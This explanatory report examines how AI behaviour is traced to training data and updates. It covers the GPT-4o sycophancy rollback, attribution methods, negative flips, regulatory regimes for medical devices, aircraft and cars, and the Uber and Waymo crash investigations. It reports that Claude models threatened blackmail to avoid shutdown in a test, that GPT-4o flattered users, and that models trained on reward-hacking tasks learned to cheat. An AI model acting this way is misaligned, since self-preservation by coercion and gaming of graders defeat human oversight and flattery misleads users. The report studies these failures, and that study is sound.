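In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have made the model sycophantic when combined. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

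If the behaviour stops when developers go back to the previous model, that is good evidence that something in the update was responsible, because going back removes all the changes at once. For the same reason, it cannot show which change mattered. Suppose that each of three changes adds 2 points to a flattery score and that users object to anything above 5. Any one or two of the changes would cause no complaints, but all three together give a score of 6. Removing any one of them would stop the complaints, so an investigator who tried removing only the first would blame it entirely.

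To confirm its account, OpenAI would have had to train versions of the model with different combinations of the changes. Starting every version from the same checkpoint would reduce the computing power needed, since the update was only a small part of GPT-4o's training.

Sycophancy is also harder to search for than mentions of goblins, because no single word identifies a flattering answer. OpenAI could count mentions of goblins in its logs, but to measure flattery it would have needed people or another model to judge the answers, and those judges might have preferred flattering answers themselves. The cause of sycophancy can also be spread thinly across the data, as Blank and colleagues found in a preference dataset.

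### Blackmail in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic found a more serious fault when it tested its Claude 4 models in a fictional company. The model could read the company's emails, which showed that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It sometimes threatened to reveal the affair. Palat reports in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of the relevant scenarios.

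In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for the model's blackmail. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally encouraged it. Training for other purposes, such as improving the model's abilities, might have had a harmful side effect. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

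They now think the gap was largely responsible. Palat reports that the team at first assumed post-training was at fault, but Kutasov and colleagues list this as only one of their initial hypotheses. In a statement on X, Anthropic named a more specific source, "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

The evidence that a gap in safety training contributed to the blackmail is stronger than the evidence that internet text did. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools, whereas the blackmail test gave the model control of an email account. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to some of the safety training, scores on this kind of test improved faster. The tasks never required the tools, so the added variety itself seems to have helped.

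A gap in training is hard to trace because attribution methods can score only the examples a model trained on, not the ones that were missing. The only way to test for a gap is to fill it and see whether the behaviour changes, as the researchers did here.

Two main findings suggest that the internet text caused the behaviour. In one, from a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although it still often misbehaved under its own name. This would make sense if safety training had taught the model to behave well as a character called Claude but had not changed its general picture of AI.

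The researchers also trained models on stories about well-behaved AIs. The first set had 14 million tokens and did not focus on blackmail, but it significantly reduced misbehaviour in the tests. A larger set that combined stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

But a remedy can work without undoing the original cause. Another dataset contained no stories, only conversations in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas. Training on its 3 million tokens lowered the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests from 22% to about 1%. If a remedy's success showed what caused a problem, this result would point to a shortage of ethical advice at least as strongly as the other results point to stories about evil AI.

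Kutasov and colleagues rule out the first two explanations partly because behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning, even in a model trained without the extra documents. However, they chose training tasks that targeted harmlessness because these were the most likely to reduce misbehaviour. The improvement is therefore weak evidence about the effects of the many other tasks in Claude 4's original training.

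None of these experiments removed the suspected text from pretraining. A direct test would pretrain two models, one with stories about hostile AI and one without, and then give both the same later training. Doing this with a model the size of Claude would be extremely expensive, and a much smaller one might not be capable of blackmail. A cheaper test would add more hostile stories to an existing model's training and check whether it blackmails more often. That could show that such text can cause blackmail, but not that it did so in Claude.

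Developers also cannot tell from a good test score that the cause is gone. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, which brought its blackmail rate close to zero. In situations very different from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

The blackmail that Engels and Nanda found in Gemini, in the same kind of test, came largely from the teacher model's answers. Two models with the same unwanted behaviour can therefore need different fixes. The finding is still compatible with Anthropic's explanation, because the teacher might have learned the behaviour from its own pretraining.

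When developers suspect that a reinforcement learning task caused a behaviour, they can often check by training with and without it. Kutasov and colleagues describe this comparison as part of Anthropic's usual process. The company has also trained a model on suspected tasks alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues (August 2026), who trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, including ones that rewarded cheating.

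The resulting model cheated and hacked often, but was no worse than the regular model on requests unrelated to hacking or grading. It would agree to harmful requests if the prompt presented them as graded tasks. The training tasks could have a much weaker effect in an ordinary training run, where they are a small part of the mix, than in this experiment, which concentrated them in one model.

### A planted behaviour with a known cause

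Nobody knows the true cause for certain in any of these cases, so nobody can say how often the methods of investigation find it. Nautiyal, an independent researcher, released BehaviorTrace, software for testing attribution methods on a behaviour with a known cause. It runs the "frobnitz" experiment described earlier, in which a small model learned to answer that invented word with "QZXBT".

The model was first fine-tuned briefly on ten examples of the right answer, so that reinforcement learning would have something to reward. Then, during an early part of the run, a random half of the model's answers could earn a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT".

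The evidence that these rewarded answers caused the behaviour comes from the removal test mentioned earlier. That test used a closely matched set-up that offered the bonus throughout training. It had only 20 test prompts, so the drops of 15 to 35 percentage points amount to 3 to 7 answers.

With one of the three random seeds, the model still gave the planted answer to about 65% of the prompts after the removal, because it had already learned the association during the initial fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning contributed to the behaviour, but an investigator who looked only at that stage would have missed the larger contribution from the initial fine-tuning.

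Ranking the training steps by gradient size did about as well as the attribution methods because of how GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in the experiment, works. GRPO has the model answer each prompt several times, subtracts the average reward for those answers from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of those rewards.

If four answers all earn 0, their adjusted scores are 0 and the model learns nothing from them. If one earns a bonus of 8 and the other three earn 0, the adjusted scores are 1.73 for the first and −0.58 for each of the others. A bonus of 1 would have given the same scores. The size of a gradient therefore depends largely on how many groups of answers had mixed rewards, and the planted bonus was causing the mix. A large gradient showed that the model had learned something in that step, but not what it had learned.

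When Nautiyal compared only the steps that had changed the model, every method scored within about 0.03 of chance. The software had stored one gradient for each step, so the methods could not distinguish the rewarded answers from the others in the same step. Calculating a separate gradient for each answer did not solve the problem. For one seed, a method scored 0.62, where 0.5 is chance, but it scored only 0.53 on a new set of answers from the same checkpoint.

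Nautiyal also found that an early version of the software kept only the first 65,536 entries of each gradient. These covered the weights for about 43 tokens, which did not include "QZXBT", so the scores from that version could not show whether the methods worked.

Nautiyal got a more encouraging result by calculating gradients for the "QZXBT" tokens alone. For all three seeds, these gradients pointed in a similar direction to a target built from places where the model had written the word, with a similarity of 0.11 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is identical. Scoring only the few words that show a behaviour may therefore work better than scoring whole answers, but it is unclear how to do this for a behaviour like flattery, which runs through an entire response.

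When a single word marks the behaviour, there is a much easier method than gradient-based attribution. Nautiyal notes that searching for the word and checking the reward finds nearly all of the planted answers. OpenAI's goblin investigation used much the same method. Gradient-based attribution would be most valuable when there is no such word to search for, but the planted-answer experiment gives little reason to trust it in those cases.

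### Measuring what pushes a trait up

Another approach is to measure how strongly training favours a trait at each point in the run. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, do this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. In its simplest form, it gives

change in the trait's average = covariance of weight and trait / average weight

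Here an answer's weight is the factor by which training multiplies its probability, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to have larger weights than answers without it.

Suppose that 10% of a model's answers contain a creature metaphor, and that these answers have a weight of 1.2 while the rest have a weight of 1. The average weight is 1.02 and the covariance is 0.018, so the share of answers with a metaphor rises by 0.018/1.02, or about 1.8 percentage points. The metaphors become more common, even if nobody intends it, as long as they tend to appear in answers that score well for any reason, which is why Soubki and colleagues call the effect hitchhiking. In language models trained with GRPO, their estimates closely tracked the changes they measured.

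Developers can also divide the covariance among several rewards. Suppose the weight of 1.2 comes from a personality reward that adds 0.3 and an accuracy reward that subtracts 0.1. The personality reward then raises the share by about 2.6 points and the accuracy reward lowers it by about 0.9. OpenAI could have used a calculation like this to work out how much of the increase under the Nerdy instructions came from the Nerdy reward. The finding that the reward favoured creatures in 76.2% of datasets shows only the direction of the effect.

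Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework with a similar purpose. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues use it to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common, and report that tests on different training pipelines and models support it. They aim to replace the mostly qualitative arguments about why models pick up bad traits with measurements, so that developers can remove the pressure responsible instead of suppressing the trait afterwards.

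The simple form of the Price equation doesn't account for a habit spreading through shared weights. OpenAI gave the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy instructions, so the equation would predict that the reward had no effect on other answers. Yet mentions of goblins became more common in those answers too.

The equation also takes the model's current answers as given. In the example at the start of this section, it would credit the reward with the whole rise from 1% to 27.9% and give no credit to the earlier stage that had raised the share from 0.01% to 1%.

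## Updating learned components in medical devices, aircraft and cars

Manufacturers of medical devices, aircraft and cars usually have to show that a change is safe before it reaches users, whereas a chatbot developer can release a new model and withdraw it if it causes problems. For ordinary software, these manufacturers follow documented links from the changed part to everything it could affect. Nobody can trace such links through a neural network, so regulators ask for other evidence about learned components, mainly records, fixed versions and new tests.

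### How engineers trace a change in ordinary software

In safety engineering, traceability means a documented link from each requirement to the design, code and tests that meet it. Developers of aircraft software usually follow DO-178C, a standard that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises in its circular *AC 20-115D*. According to *Live Traceability for Airborne Systems Development*, a page from Jama Software, which sells tracking tools, the standard requires links from system requirements to high-level software requirements, from those to low-level requirements, and from low-level requirements to source code. Both levels of software requirement also need links to tests.

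A warning system for pilots might have these linked items:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System requirement | Warn the crew if the aircraft descends too fast near the ground |
| High-level requirement | Below 500 metres, sound the warning if the descent exceeds 10 metres per second |
| Low-level requirement | Compare the measured descent rate with the stored limit of 10 |
| Source code | The line that makes the comparison |
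| Tests | Descent rates of 9.9 and 10.1 at a height of 400 metres |

Suppose the manufacturer raises the limit to 12. Engineers follow the links to the two software requirements, the stored number and the tests, all of which need revision. The FAA's *AC 00-69* explains that a change impact analysis should cover requirements, design and code that the change affects, as well as those it modifies. If another component cuts engine power when the warning sounds, engineers have to review that component too.

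The fuel gauge uses neither the limit nor the warning. If the engineers can show that it is isolated from both, its old test results still count. Reusing those results saves a great deal of work, but it depends on finding every connection. Two components might share a variable that nobody noticed, which is why the FAA circular also discusses how to analyse the data and control passed between components.

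### Why the links stop at the network

Two standards organisations, SAE International and EUROCAE, are jointly writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft. According to their 2025 presentation on the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, engineers can trace conventional source code to requirements, but they cannot trace a machine-learned detailed design directly to the system's purpose.

The developer of a network that must recognise a runway in light rain can link this requirement to photographs of rainy runways in the training data, to the network as a whole and to a set of tests. But no particular weights implement "light rain". If the developer adds photographs taken at night and retrains the network, this can change every weight it uses for rain, so the only safe conclusion of a change impact analysis is that anything the network does may have changed.

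Developers often keep a network's early layers fixed and retrain only the last ones. They can then verify that the early layers are identical, but this doesn't solve the problem, because every photograph, including the rainy ones, still passes through the retrained layers.

Engineers can still isolate the whole network from the rest of the aircraft. If one network finds runways and a separate one monitors the engine, retraining the first leaves the second unchanged. The draft standard puts this kind of boundary around a machine learning constituent, which it defines as one or more models together with the data processing they need, and treats as a single unit for assurance. Engineers can still trace requirements and tests as far as that boundary.

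Rules written for ordinary software can be awkward to apply to learned components. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes that a company using a ready-made model should identify functions it doesn't need and prepare to deactivate them. A programmer can remove an unused module from ordinary software, but a neural network's functions can share weights. Even if a developer can block an unwanted output, the outputs the company wants may depend on the same weights.

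### Negative flips

A retrained model can be more accurate overall and still fail cases that the old one got right. Researchers call these cases negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), the study that introduced the usual measure, defines the negative flip rate as

(cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all test cases)

Suppose a manufacturer tests two versions of a diagnostic network on the same 10,000 scans. The old version makes 500 errors, and the new one makes 400, including 150 that the old version did not make.

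| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,350 | 150 | 9,500 |
| Old version wrong | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The update fixes 250 errors (a positive flip rate of 2.5%) and introduces 150 (a negative flip rate of 1.5%). The error rate falls by the difference, from 5% to 4%. More than a third of the new version's errors are on scans that the old version read correctly.

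The manufacturer cannot tell this from the two error totals alone and has to compare the versions scan by scan. If the old version also made all 400 of the new version's errors, there would be no negative flips. If the two versions made unrelated errors, there would be about 380, which is 4% of the 9,500 scans that the old version got right.

This comparison also shows whether the improvement is more than luck. Only the 400 scans that one version got right and the other got wrong are relevant. If the versions were equally good, the difference between the number of fixes and new errors would typically be about √400 = 20. The actual difference is 100, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With a tenth as many scans, there would be 25 fixes and 15 new errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

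Negative flips can also be concentrated in one place. Suppose 600 of the scans come from a clinic with an unusual scanner, where the old version made 30 errors. If the update fixes 10 of these but introduces 60 new ones, the clinic's error rate rises from 5% to 13.3%, while the rate everywhere else falls from 5% to 3.4%. The totals are the same as in the table, but a doctor at that clinic would be right to want the old version back.

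Later studies have found negative flips after many kinds of update. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports a high negative flip rate when developers add data in the obvious way, by starting again from a pretrained model and fine-tuning it on all the old data plus some new data. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) studies negative flips in active learning, where a developer repeatedly adds labelled examples and retrains.

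For language models, *MUSCLE* (2024) reports negative flip rates above 60% for some combinations of update and task. The rates were especially high for tasks such as summarising conversations, where quality is a continuous score and small changes matter more, so the 60% figure does not mean that 60% of correct answers became wrong. The study also found more negative flips when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. This is consistent with the fact that if accuracy doesn't change, there must be one new error for every error fixed.

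In security, an attacker can exploit any new failure. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) distinguishes negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, from forgetting, which is a fall in overall performance on older data. It compares two updates with the same net change in accuracy, one with negative flips on 1 case in 10 and the other on 3 in 10. If accuracy rises by 1 in 10, the first update fixes two of every ten cases and breaks one, while the second fixes four and breaks three. Either update might let through a malicious app that the old detector blocked, but the second creates more such openings.

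*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes how an update can make a model easier to fool. The old and new versions may both classify a case correctly, but an attacker who alters it slightly can fool only the new one. An accuracy test with no altered cases would miss this regression.

A system can also regress even when nobody has retrained the component that gives the answer. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines what happens when a developer replaces the retriever, which finds documents for each query. A new retriever that is better on average can still do worse on individual queries, so users may see new failures.

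A negative flip shows which case got worse, but not what in the training caused it. The cause may be the new data or the retraining itself, since models trained with different random seeds also make errors on different cases. The manufacturer could test this by retraining on the old data with a new seed. If this control version also got about 150 scans wrong that the old version got right, the added data would be a poor explanation for the total number of flips. Finding the cause of one particular flip would require the repeated retraining described earlier.

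### Reducing the number of new failures

Most remedies keep the new model close to the old one where the old one was right. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes how Xie and colleagues set this up as an optimisation problem:

minimise the new model's loss, subject to negative flip rate ≤ c

Here c is zero or a small constant. Gradient-based training cannot easily enforce this limit, because most small changes to the weights leave the number of flips unchanged, and the rest change it abruptly. Xie and colleagues therefore replace the limit with distillation, which adds a penalty when the new model's outputs differ from the old model's.

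Another remedy averages the two models' weights:

final weights = (1 − a) × old weights + a × retrained weights

When a is 0.5, a weight that was 1.0 in the old model and 1.4 in the retrained one becomes 1.2. A smaller a keeps the result closer to the old model, which tends to preserve the old model's correct answers but may also preserve its mistakes. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* uses this method to look for a model with few negative flips and the same accuracy as the retrained one.

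Whether an update flips a correct answer to a wrong one also depends on the margin, which is how far the score for the right label exceeds the highest score for a wrong one. An update that reduces the margin by 0.06 would flip a case with a margin of 0.05 but not one with a margin of 0.4. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) proposes a way to preserve margins during an update and reports consistently fewer negative flips on two large collections of photographs, with the same or better overall accuracy. But it also notes that even confident, correct answers can flip, for example if the model relied on a misleading pattern.

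*MUSCLE* trains an additional component, called a compatibility adapter, for the updated language model. In one update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this substantially lowered the negative flip rate, from 10.27% to 6.10%, but about one test case in 16 still got worse.

A developer can also choose between the old and new models' answers case by case, but must then keep both models running. The more cautious abstention method in the 2026 paper leaves an existing model for questions about images unchanged and adds only the option of declining to answer. The developer sets the threshold for declining by measuring how many previously correct answers would be lost. This update cannot produce new wrong answers, though it may withhold correct ones. In a hospital, a doctor could handle the withheld cases, but a car at speed may have nobody ready to take over.

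None of these remedies involves finding the training examples that caused the flips. They also apply only to cases developers can measure, so a model with no negative flips on 10,000 test scans may still have some on the next 10,000.

### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers agree on some updates with it in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan with the original application to market the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

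Predetermined change control plans are particularly useful for AI devices that their makers expect to change over time, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024). That article covers the final guidance of December 2024. The current version dates from 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review.

A plan for the diagnostic network might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals if the error rate on a fixed test set stays at or below 5%. The update from 500 errors to 400 would pass. It would fail if the plan also limited negative flips to 1%, or required that the network not get noticeably worse at any clinic. The protection a plan offers therefore depends on which measurements the manufacturer and the FDA agree on before anyone has seen the update.

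The plan records what the manufacturer will change and how it will check the result. The manufacturer doesn't have to show which training scans caused any particular reading. It might say that the new version was trained on 20,000 more scans and passed the agreed tests, without knowing why the readings of the 150 scans flipped.

### Learning assurance for aircraft

EASA's concept paper proposes learning assurance as an extension of the methods for ordinary aircraft software. The aim is to gain enough confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements on data it was not trained on.

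Much of what EASA asks for concerns records. The company seeking approval should be able to trace each dataset back to its source, including the intermediate versions, and reproduce every operation on the data. It should record how the loss and errors changed during training, and keep the data, the tools that transformed it and the final model under version control. These records cover many of the things needed to replay training, though EASA does not ask for the weights after every step.

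The paper also calls for a frozen model, whose weights do not change after training. EASA does not currently accept systems that keep learning in operation. Converting a frozen model to run on an aircraft's computer can still alter its outputs, so the company has to check that the converted model still has the properties of the trained one.

One of EASA's objectives comes close to addressing what training contributed. It calls for an analysis of how stable the learning algorithm is under changes to training, such as replaced data points, labelling errors or different starting weights. A developer might retrain ten times with small random changes to the data and find that accuracy stays between 95.8% and 96.1%. This would show that the procedure reliably produces a model of similar quality, but not which photograph led to a particular mistake. As with seeds, individual answers can change even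 when overall accuracy is steady.

EASA also wants developers and accident investigators to have explanations of a model's behaviour, including what in the input caused an output. An explanation that glare on the runway caused a misreading could be enough, without identifying any training data. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) nevertheless acknowledges that nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and learning process behind it. In practice, the agency responds by asking for evidence about both.

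The draft from SAE and EUROCAE also relies on measured performance. It treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified, or neither. SAE, EUROCAE and EASA all limit how critical a learned component can be. Aircraft software has assurance levels from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. EASA's 2024 paper initially excludes levels A and B for models trained on labelled data, and the draft standard allows nothing more critical than C. Air traffic control software has its own numbered levels, and the draft would allow the second most critical, which EASA's paper initially excludes.

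These limits apply before anyone examines a particular network's test results. They reduce the harm an unexplained failure could cause, which is sensible when neither testing nor tracing can rule out such a failure.

The rules are still developing. In the summer of 2025, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments on its first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. Its target is now 31 December 2026, according to its EUROCAE page, *WG-114*, with a separate report on reinforcement learning planned for mid-2027. EASA (2026) has also consulted on a third version of its concept paper, which covers reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. Each round of reinforcement learning depends on the model's earlier behaviour, so tracing the source data will reveal less of what shaped the result.

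### Specifications and update rules for cars

ISO/PAS 8800:2024 is the main specification on AI safety for road vehicles. It is voluntary and extends existing car safety standards to systems with learned components. Manufacturers who follow it build a safety argument from evidence about the training data, the model's development, its tests and its performance on the road. They may conclude that a detector misses cyclists because the training data contains too few of them at night. This hypothesis is useful, but they could confirm it only by adding night-time cyclists to the data and retraining.

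UN Regulation No. 156 covers vehicle software updates in the European Union, Japan and many other places, though not in the United States. It requires manufacturers to have a system for managing updates, with records of the software versions in their approved vehicles. Before an update, a manufacturer has to determine whether the change affects any approved system and which other systems depend on the updated one.

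A carmaker can say which version of a pedestrian-detection network is in each car and that the braking system depends on the network's output. It can also restore a saved version if an update goes wrong. But the dependencies it has to identify are between systems, and knowing them does not show whether retraining the network on snowy roads affected its detection of pedestrians in rain. The carmaker has to test for that.

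### The EU AI Act

Article 11 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to prepare technical documentation and keep it up to date. Under Annex IV, the documentation should cover the training methods, the origin and main characteristics of the training data, and the test results. Article 12 requires the systems to be able to log events automatically while they operate.

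The Act describes these logs as a way to ensure traceability, but the word means something different here than in DO-178C. An operating log might record that version 3.2 processed a certain scan at 10:14 and detected no tumour. This helps an investigator identify the model and the input, but the log would not contain the training steps that led to this result.

Under the Act, a change requires a new assessment if it is a substantial modification, meaning that it alters the system's intended purpose, or that the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance. For systems that keep learning after they go on sale, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented do not count as substantial. This resembles the FDA's approach, which also requires the provider to document and assess changes but not to trace individual outputs to training data.

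The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The EU AI Act applies to aircraft and cars only indirectly, through their own industries' rules. For aviation, EASA has proposed detailed specifications in response to Chapter III, Section 2, which contains the documentation and logging requirements. The rule on reassessing a system after a substantial modification is in a different section, so aviation keeps its own procedures for approving changes.

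### Whether testing is enough

Regulators in all three industries can approve an update without knowing which training data caused the model's behaviour. One argument for this is that tests directly measure what the frozen model does, which is what affects patients and passengers. Attribution scores for a large model are estimates that agree only modestly with the results of retraining. Requiring such scores might do little except make regulators overconfident.

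Testing also works regardless of how complicated the model is. EASA's concept paper discusses a theoretical alternative, which bounds the difference between a model's error rate on its training data and its error rate in operation. With n training examples, a measure of the model's complexity d, and a probability δ that the bound fails, the difference is less than

√((d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

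If d is 1,000, n is a million and δ is 0.05, the bound is about 0.087. A model with a 1% error rate in training could then have an error rate of almost 10% in operation. If d is also a million, which is modest for a neural network, the bound rises to 0.83, which is too large to be useful. EASA concludes that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless they are trained on an unreasonable amount of data.

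A separate test set gives a much better guarantee. With 10,000 independent test cases, a standard bound puts the measured error rate within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence, however many weights the network has. The test cases must represent real use, and the developer must not have used them to improve the model. EASA warns that correcting a model after a disappointing test may invalidate the test set, in which case the developer needs a new one. Frequent updates therefore require a continuing supply of new test cases.

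The case for tracing is strongest for rare failures, which tests can easily miss. If a model fails on 1 case in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 random tests will miss the failure. For a failure on 1 case in 100,000, the chance is about 90%. At that rate, a device that handles ten million cases a year would fail about 100 times a year. Passing all 10,000 tests shows, with 95% confidence, only that a model fails on fewer than about 3 cases in 10,000.

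Developers can look for rare failures more efficiently by deliberately testing difficult conditions, and EASA requires tests of edge cases and of inputs designed to fool the model. But developers have to think of those conditions first. A report from ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, also warns that tests may miss edge cases in poorly behaved models.

Tracing would not find most of these failures either, because an investigator needs an output to trace. It helps mainly after the first failure. Suppose a device misses a tumour, and the manufacturer adds that scan to its tests and retrains the device until it reads the scan correctly. This may fix that one reading and leave similar failures in place. If the manufacturer could trace the error to 200 mislabelled training scans from one hospital, correcting the labels could also prevent failures that nobody has seen yet. The manufacturer could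 also check whether its other devices were trained on the same scans.

Some evidence from language models supports both parts of this argument. Training Claude on scenarios resembling the blackmail test did not prevent misbehaviour in very different situations, whereas tracing OLMo 2's fault to data from four models led to an effective repair. Neither result comes from a medical device, aircraft or car, and the OLMo fault was unusually easy to trace. The results suggest that tracing can improve a repair, but they do not suggest that it should be a condition of approval.

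For a single update, careful testing against the old version and the ability to return to it seem more useful than any current attribution method. For a repeated or serious failure, the manufacturer should also test the suspected cause by retraining with and without the 200 scans, using several seeds for each. Accident investigators and courts may later want the same comparison, which is possible only if the manufacturer has kept the data, training settings and earlier versions. The record-keeping rules therefore matter for tracing, even though none of them requires tracing.

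## Finding causes after an accident and proving them in law

After an accident involving a system that uses machine learning, investigators can usually establish what the system detected and did, and often which design decision let it cause harm. They rarely establish what in its training made it behave that way. Courts seldom need to know, because a claimant has to link an injury to a defective product or careless conduct, not to a training example.

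### What recordings and replays can establish

A driverless car can record its sensor data, its software version, the label it gave each object, the path it predicted for that object, and its commands to the brakes and steering. A medical device might keep the scan, the model version and the score. From such records, investigators can try to make three kinds of finding:

| Finding | Question | Example |
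|---|---|---|
| Operational | What did the system perceive and do? | The car labelled a pedestrian as a vehicle and did not brake |
| Design | Which design decision allowed this? | The software ignored an object's earlier positions when its label changed |
| Training | Which training data or update produced the behaviour? | The training data contained too few people pushing bicycles at night |

Recordings alone are often enough for an operational finding. For a design finding, investigators can replay the accident by running the same software version on the recorded sensor data. If the replay reproduces the recorded outputs, they can change one rule and run it again. If the car now brakes in time, changing that rule made the difference in this case. They can also run the previous release on the same recording to see whether an update introduced the failure.

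A replay becomes less reliable once the changed software acts differently from the original. If the changed software brakes two seconds earlier, the later camera images were taken from places the car would not have reached. Investigators then need a simulation, and its result depends on how they assume other people would have moved.

To trace an accident to a model's training, investigators need the training records, and to get a reliable answer they also need to retrain the model. Comparing releases of the model can narrow the cause to one update, but that update may combine new data, a new random seed and rewritten code.

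### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the vehicle's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The table summarises the sequence from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

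| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
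| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The first label came from the radar and the rest came from the lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The system never labelled the woman as a pedestrian.

The wrong labels caused serious errors because the software used an object's label to predict its movement. It assigned most labelled objects a likely goal, so it expected a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane to continue along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions. It could not calculate speed from a single position, so it often treated her as stationary.

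Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 3.6 metres in the 2.6 seconds between the second and sixth rows of the table, which is most of the width of a lane (about 4.1 metres). Comparing her positions over that time would probably have shown that she was moving towards the car's lane, however the software classified her.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding the pedestrian required harder braking than its limits allowed. It suppressed braking for one second, a delay meant to let false alarms resolve or the human operator take over. It then sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard when that would only make a collision less severe. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

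Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. These results assume that the sensors worked perfectly.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Its technical findings were about operation and design, and none of its findings mentions training data.

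The NTSB did not fully explain the wrong labels. In one passage, it attributes them to the lack of a crosswalk and to a design that did not consider jaywalking. In another, it says that the system could identify pedestrians but would not give them the goal of jaywalking, and that identifying objects is hard for any such system. The second account seems more plausible, since a rule about where pedestrians are likely to go should not make the system label one as a vehicle. Too few training images of people pushing bicycles at night might explain the labels, but only retraining could have tested this.

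Uber later simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to avoid her. By the time Uber resumed road tests in December, it had changed several parts of the system, including the rule about ignoring earlier positions. As with the withdrawn GPT-4o update, comparing whole versions cannot show which change mattered.

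The NTSB could recommend useful improvements without tracing the mislabeling to the network's training. It expected a system still under development to mislabel some objects, so it wanted other protections to prevent a crash when that happened. Tracing the mislabeling to its cause in training could have helped Uber identify which other people or objects its network was likely to mislabel.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

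In autumn 2025, driverless cars operated by Waymo, an Alphabet company, repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. An official at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, noted in an email to Waymo that the local school district had documented 19 violations (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

Waymo submitted its explanation in December through NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The cars had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature had not caused this problem before the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that release, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle,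 and the car drove on.

This account identifies the update and the design decision that turned a wrong prediction into a violation. An old feature and a new prediction method together caused the behaviour, so removing either could have stopped it. But Waymo did not say whether the new method used different training data, a retrained network or rewritten code. The field for the cause is blank, and the explanation in the defect description does not mention training.

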